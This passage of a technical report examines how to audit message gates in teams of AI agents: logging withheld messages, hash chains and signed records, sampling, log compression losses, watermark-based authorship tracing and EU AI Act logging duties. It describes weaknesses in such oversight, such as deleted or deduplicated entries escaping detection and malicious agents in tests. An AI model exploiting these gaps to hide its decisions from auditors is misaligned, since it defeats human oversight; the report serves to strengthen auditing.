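Most of the entry is redundant when the gate works properly, because anyone with the reading and the rule can calculate the score and the outcome. The reading adds 0.76 bits of information beyond the channel log on each silent shift, which is nine shifts in ten, and none when A sends a message. That averages about 0.69 bits per shift, or 688 bits (86 bytes) over 1,000 shifts. Full entries of 500 bytes each would take about 450 kilobytes for the 900 silent shifts. The extra data makes it possible to check the gate, since a recorded score that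 differs from the calculated one means that something went wrong.

For a gate with a language model judge, the operator should also keep the card the judge received, the judge's answer and confidence, and the exact model version. For the Minecraft gate, that text would fit in about a kilobyte.

Writing signed records takes little time. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, their own tool for intercepting an agent's tool calls before they run. It scans each call for risks, checks it against policies, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It writes a signed record of every decision, including blocks, as a gate log would for messages. The median overhead was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and one call in a hundred took more than 23.1 milliseconds. These figures cover the whole process, so writing a gate entry alone could well be faster.

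A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so its users would hardly notice a delay of this size. The trigger for the pendulum on a cart has only about 10 milliseconds per decision, so it would have to act first and write the entry afterwards.

### Telling an empty record from a missing one

If the auditor finds no entry for shift 413, either nothing happened or the software failed to record something that did. Nian and colleagues leave open the general problem of telling these apart. The pump is an easier case because A should write exactly one entry per shift, even if the sensor gives no reading, so a jump from 412 to 414 shows that an entry is missing.

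Someone could delete an entry from a log and renumber the rest. A hash chain makes this detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. But deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that solves this problem for messages between agents. At the end of each fixed period, the system signs a code computed from all the period's messages and gives the same code to every party, including the machine's manufacturer, the factory and the insurer. Anyone can then detect a later deletion.

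Language-model agents don't work in shifts, so it is harder to know when an entry was due. The Minecraft gate runs only when the software detects a construction problem, and an unbroken series of entry numbers would not show when it should have run but didn't. One remedy is to write an entry whenever an agent receives new information and mark it "gate not run" where that applies. In the connector case, the log would then show that the delivery agent had read the note and that no gate had scored the message.

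Du and Chen also treat some unsent messages as causes. Their system divides responsibility for accidents among people, robots and AI agents, and it can count an order to halt that nobody gave. Each cause gets a grade of

1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is the smallest set of events that would have to change to prevent the accident, and W is any set of other events that the calculation has to hold fixed. If an order to halt would have prevented the accident by itself, its absence gets a grade of 1. If two agents each gave a command that was enough to cause the accident, both commands would have to change, so each gets ½.

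The system counts an unsent message as an omission only if someone had registered a duty to send it. Nobody required A to report weak warnings, so its silence on shift 412 wouldn't count. If evidence is missing, the system reports a range of grades. Deleting records can widen an agent's range but can't raise its lower end, so a party can't incriminate an honest agent by destroying evidence.

### Three ways to log less

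The pump's 900 entries are easy to store. A large team of language-model agents may make many more decisions, each based on pages of private state, and the team's operator may want to store only some of them.

One option is to keep a random 5% of the silent decisions, or about 45 entries per 1,000 shifts. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 silent breakdowns is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

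The sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular breakdown, so it is of little use to someone investigating a single complaint.

A sample is much better for detecting a trend in the number of weak warnings. It should contain about 10, give or take 3. If wear on the pump doubles the number of weak warnings, the sample should contain about 20, and a maintenance team would probably notice. The sample still couldn't show whether the risk of a breakdown after a weak warning had risen from 15% to 25%, because 10 warnings would be followed by 1.5 breakdowns on average at the old risk and 2.5 at the new one.

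The operator can do better by delaying deletion. If the software keeps every entry for a short time and then saves all those that preceded a breakdown, the auditor gets all 40. Including the random sample, the software then keeps about 83 entries per 1,000 shifts. The delay must be longer than the harm takes to appear. For the pump that is one shift, but the customer with the wrong connector complained a week later, and some harms take years.

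Another option is to log only the decisions that look risky. Suppose A logs every shift on which it sends no message but puts the chance of a fault above 10%. That takes 200 entries, one for each weak warning. If the software never fails, the entries and messages together reveal every reading, because a message means a strong warning, an entry means a weak one, and neither means a normal reading.

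If the software fails to log 5% of the weak warnings, the auditor will mistake 10 of them for normal readings. On average, 1.5 of the shifts with those unlogged warnings end in a breakdown, compared with 10 breakdowns after real normal readings. The auditor would then be wrong about 13% of the breakdowns for which the record seems to show that A had no warning.

A more serious weakness is that logging by risk omits any decision whose risk is underestimated. The delivery agent's gate gave "type B arrived" a low score because most deliveries are correct, so the message was not sent. A risk score based on the same assumption would also keep it out of the log, leaving no record of either error.

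*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score to choose which outputs an auditing agent should check during a run. The score is the number of rounds since the agent that produced the output was last checked, multiplied by the number of outputs that depend on that output, including itself. A scheduler then picks the checks that remove the most unchecked risk from the outputs that follow. In tests where some agents were malicious, this raised the team's average score from 0.44 to 0.82, about the same as without an attack. It used 17% fewer tokens than a method that checks agents in every round.

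Those are good results for checking outputs, but the same score would be a poor guide to which withheld messages to log. No later output depends on a withheld message, so the score's second factor would always be 1, the lowest possible value.

The third option is to include the audit in the gate's design. The designer picks the messages and log entries that keep the total of the team's loss and the cost of both as low as possible, subject to

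I(Y; H | M, R) ≤ ε.

Y is the answer to the audit question, H is the agents' full information, M is the channel log and R is the gate log. The condition limits how much more an auditor with both logs could learn about Y from H. If Y is whether A had a warning before a silent breakdown and ε is 0, the gate can meet the condition by logging the 200 weak warnings.

The gate must be able to log a message without sending it. Suppose its objective counts the auditor's losses the same as the team's. Without A's readings, the auditor loses 2.5 per silent breakdown, or 100 per 1,000 shifts. Sending B the 200 weak warnings would add 400 to the total loss, so a gate that could only send or stay silent would still withhold them. Logging them is worthwhile if each entry adds less than 0.5.

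Control engineers apply a stricter form of this requirement to systems that move between a finite number of states. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes a model in which an observer sees only some events. The observer's estimate is the set of all states consistent with the sequence of visible events. A fault is diagnosable if, once it has happened, the observer can always be certain of it within a limited number of further events. To use fewer sensors or messages, engineers can look for the smallest set of reported events that keeps every fault diagnosable.

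In the pump example, the "fault" to diagnose is that A had a weak warning and sent no message. The channel log shows only "breakdown" whether A had a weak warning or a normal reading beforehand, so an auditor can't diagnose the fault from that log, however long they wait. Recording either weak warnings or normal readings would fix this, and recording weak warnings would take fewer entries because they are rarer.

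A could also save up its weak warnings and list them in its next message to B, which would reveal every reading it hadn't reported without adding any messages. Each message would be longer, and the auditor would wait ten shifts on average for the next strong warning. If the pump broke down for good before then, A would never send the list.

The software around a language model has few enough states to list, although the model itself does not. An engineer could therefore use Yin's method to check whether a log distinguishes between the Minecraft gate's low scores, cooldowns and faults.

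### What compression removes first

An operator can also record everything and shrink the log later. Security teams often do this with operating-system logs, which record each program that starts and each file it opens and can exceed a terabyte per machine per month. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) measured how much evidence survives the shrinking.

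They use three measures. The strictest counts every dropped event as a loss. The second counts only events that show a new flow of information, and the third only those that distinguish the attack from normal activity. The researchers staged six attacks, marked the relevant events by hand, and compared their own method, LogApprox, with their versions of four older ones:

| Method | What it drops | Share of log removed | Attack evidence kept |
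|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated events with no new flow of information | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about files and programs that no longer exist and affected nothing else | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | Repeated file access that fits a program's usual pattern | 42–65% | 100% |
| Full dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed to trace causes or effects | 85% | 7–94% |
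| Source dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed to trace causes | 91% | 7–94% |

The last column uses the third measure. The log-size figures come from other, larger datasets, and the last two methods share one range.

The two methods that removed the most still kept enough to identify the programs and files that led to an event, but they kept at most 17% of the evidence in the two worst attacks. LogApprox did better by merging file access that follows a program's usual pattern and leaving unusual file access, program starts and network connections unchanged. But by the second measure, it kept only 36% of the evidence in its worst case.

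These results don't apply to gate logs, because withheld messages look like the kind of data these methods discard. The pump's gate is silent on 90% of shifts, so a method that merges routine events would merge those silences first. Garbage collection removes a temporary file that a program creates and then deletes without any other program reading it, and a draft that loses the DALA auction can also be created and deleted without being read by anyone else. Dependence-preserving methods keep what an investigator needs to trace an outcome to its causes, and a message that never reached anyone isn't on that path.

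Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022) identify groups of log-reduction methods that work well together in *FAuST*, so an operator may run several on the same log, and any of them could remove an entry. The operator should exempt gate entries from all of them, or first test what they do to a log with many decisions not to send a message.

Small losses of detail can also matter. *Ellipsis* (2022), a method for machines that must respond within fixed times, replaces familiar sequences of events with templates. In an example from a drone's autopilot, the reconstructed record keeps the order of events and the arguments that matter to an investigation. It gives an 11-nanosecond interval instead of the exact time, which would hardly matter to an auditor. But it also omits the serial number, which an auditor would need to detect a missing entry in a gate log.

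The system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) removes duplicate entries before it signs the rest. This saves computation and storage, but the signatures protect only the entries it kept. If the software wrongly treats two weak warnings as duplicates and drops one, the remaining signatures will still be valid.

### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes only the team's final output survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a way to work out which agent wrote which part.

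Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probability of each token it writes. An auditor with a list of the keys moves a window along the text, scores how well each key fits the text in the window, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes. Changing the probabilities had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy in two sets of maths problems.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The order in which agents followed one another in the text also closely matched the true order, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

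The researchers then removed the agents' names from the failure logs in Who&When. An auditing model identified the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of cases without the signals and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them, depending on how it read the log. When the names were present, it identified the agent in 33% to 54% of cases.

The method requires every agent to use its key while writing. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test the method against agents that try to remove or forge the signal. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may not reflect who communicated with whom.

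If an agent never writes a message, the method has no signal to detect. In the connector case, it could confirm that the order agent wrote "order closed", but it couldn't reveal that the delivery agent had read "type B". It could identify the author of a withheld draft only if the operator had saved the draft, and a gate log would then already record the author.

### Problems a gate log doesn't solve

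A gate entry's usefulness depends on the private state it refers to. If the entry for shift 412 is kept for five years but A's sensor records are kept for only 30 days, most of the entry's references will soon point to deleted records. The operator should either keep both for the same length of time or copy the relevant passage into the entry.

Copying the withheld message can create a privacy problem, particularly if the gate withheld it because it contained personal data. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but they don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit. Hashing lets A keep the reading private and later prove that it hasn't changed. But the pump has only three possible readings, so anyone could hash all three and see which matches. To prevent this, A has to combine the reading with a long random number before hashing, and keep that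 number secret until the audit.

The records may also belong to different organisations. If the sensor's manufacturer runs A and the factory runs B, neither has all the records, and each has a reason to withhold any that make it look bad. Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how such parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record. The shared codes in Du and Chen's system stop one party from rewriting messages that the others already know about. But the system doesn't require anyone to disclose private state, and it can't detect influence that bypasses its message channel.

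A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. If A misreads a strong warning as a weak one, the gate will follow the rule correctly, withhold the warning, and sign a false entry. An auditor can catch this only by comparing entries with a source that A didn't write, such as the sensor's memory. The problem is worse when a language model fills in the features, because its description of its situation may be wrong in ways that no simple check would find.

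An auditor can't recover reasoning that the software didn't store. Asking the Minecraft judge for its reasons afterwards produces new text, which may not describe what led to the original answer. The auditor can also rerun the judge. Du and Chen can repeat a run exactly if the operator has kept the same model weights, software versions and random seeds, and processes one request at a time. If another company hosts the model, they can only repeat the run many times and estimate how often the result recurs.

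### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor how it operates. The article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A team that relied on Claude Code's transcripts for this would have to extend the default 30-day retention period.

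These duties don't apply yet. Du and Chen describe the obligation to keep logs as already in force, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, leaves Articles 12, 19 and 26 themselves unchanged. There are now two main dates:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
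| AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the first date. Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Most teams of agents that write software or process orders would fall outside both groups, so Article 12 wouldn't require them to log anything.

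A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in products, the European Commission can also limit the logging duty where a product safety law already gives equivalent protection.

Whether Article 12 applies to the pump depends on where the pump is used. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of its requirements, including Article 12, don't apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this was to avoid an overlap with the EU's machinery law. An AI system in an ordinary factory pump would therefore mostly come under that law. If the same system were a safety component in a public water supply, it could count as critical infrastructure, and Article 12 would apply from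 December 2027.

The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to order the operators it supervises to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting a gate log, but it can't recover decisions that the company never recorded.

Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents or decisions not to send them. A weak warning about a pump in a water supply seems relevant to identifying a risk, which is a good reason to record it even when the gate withholds it. A normal reading is less clearly relevant to identifying a risk, but it could still matter for monitoring how the system operates.
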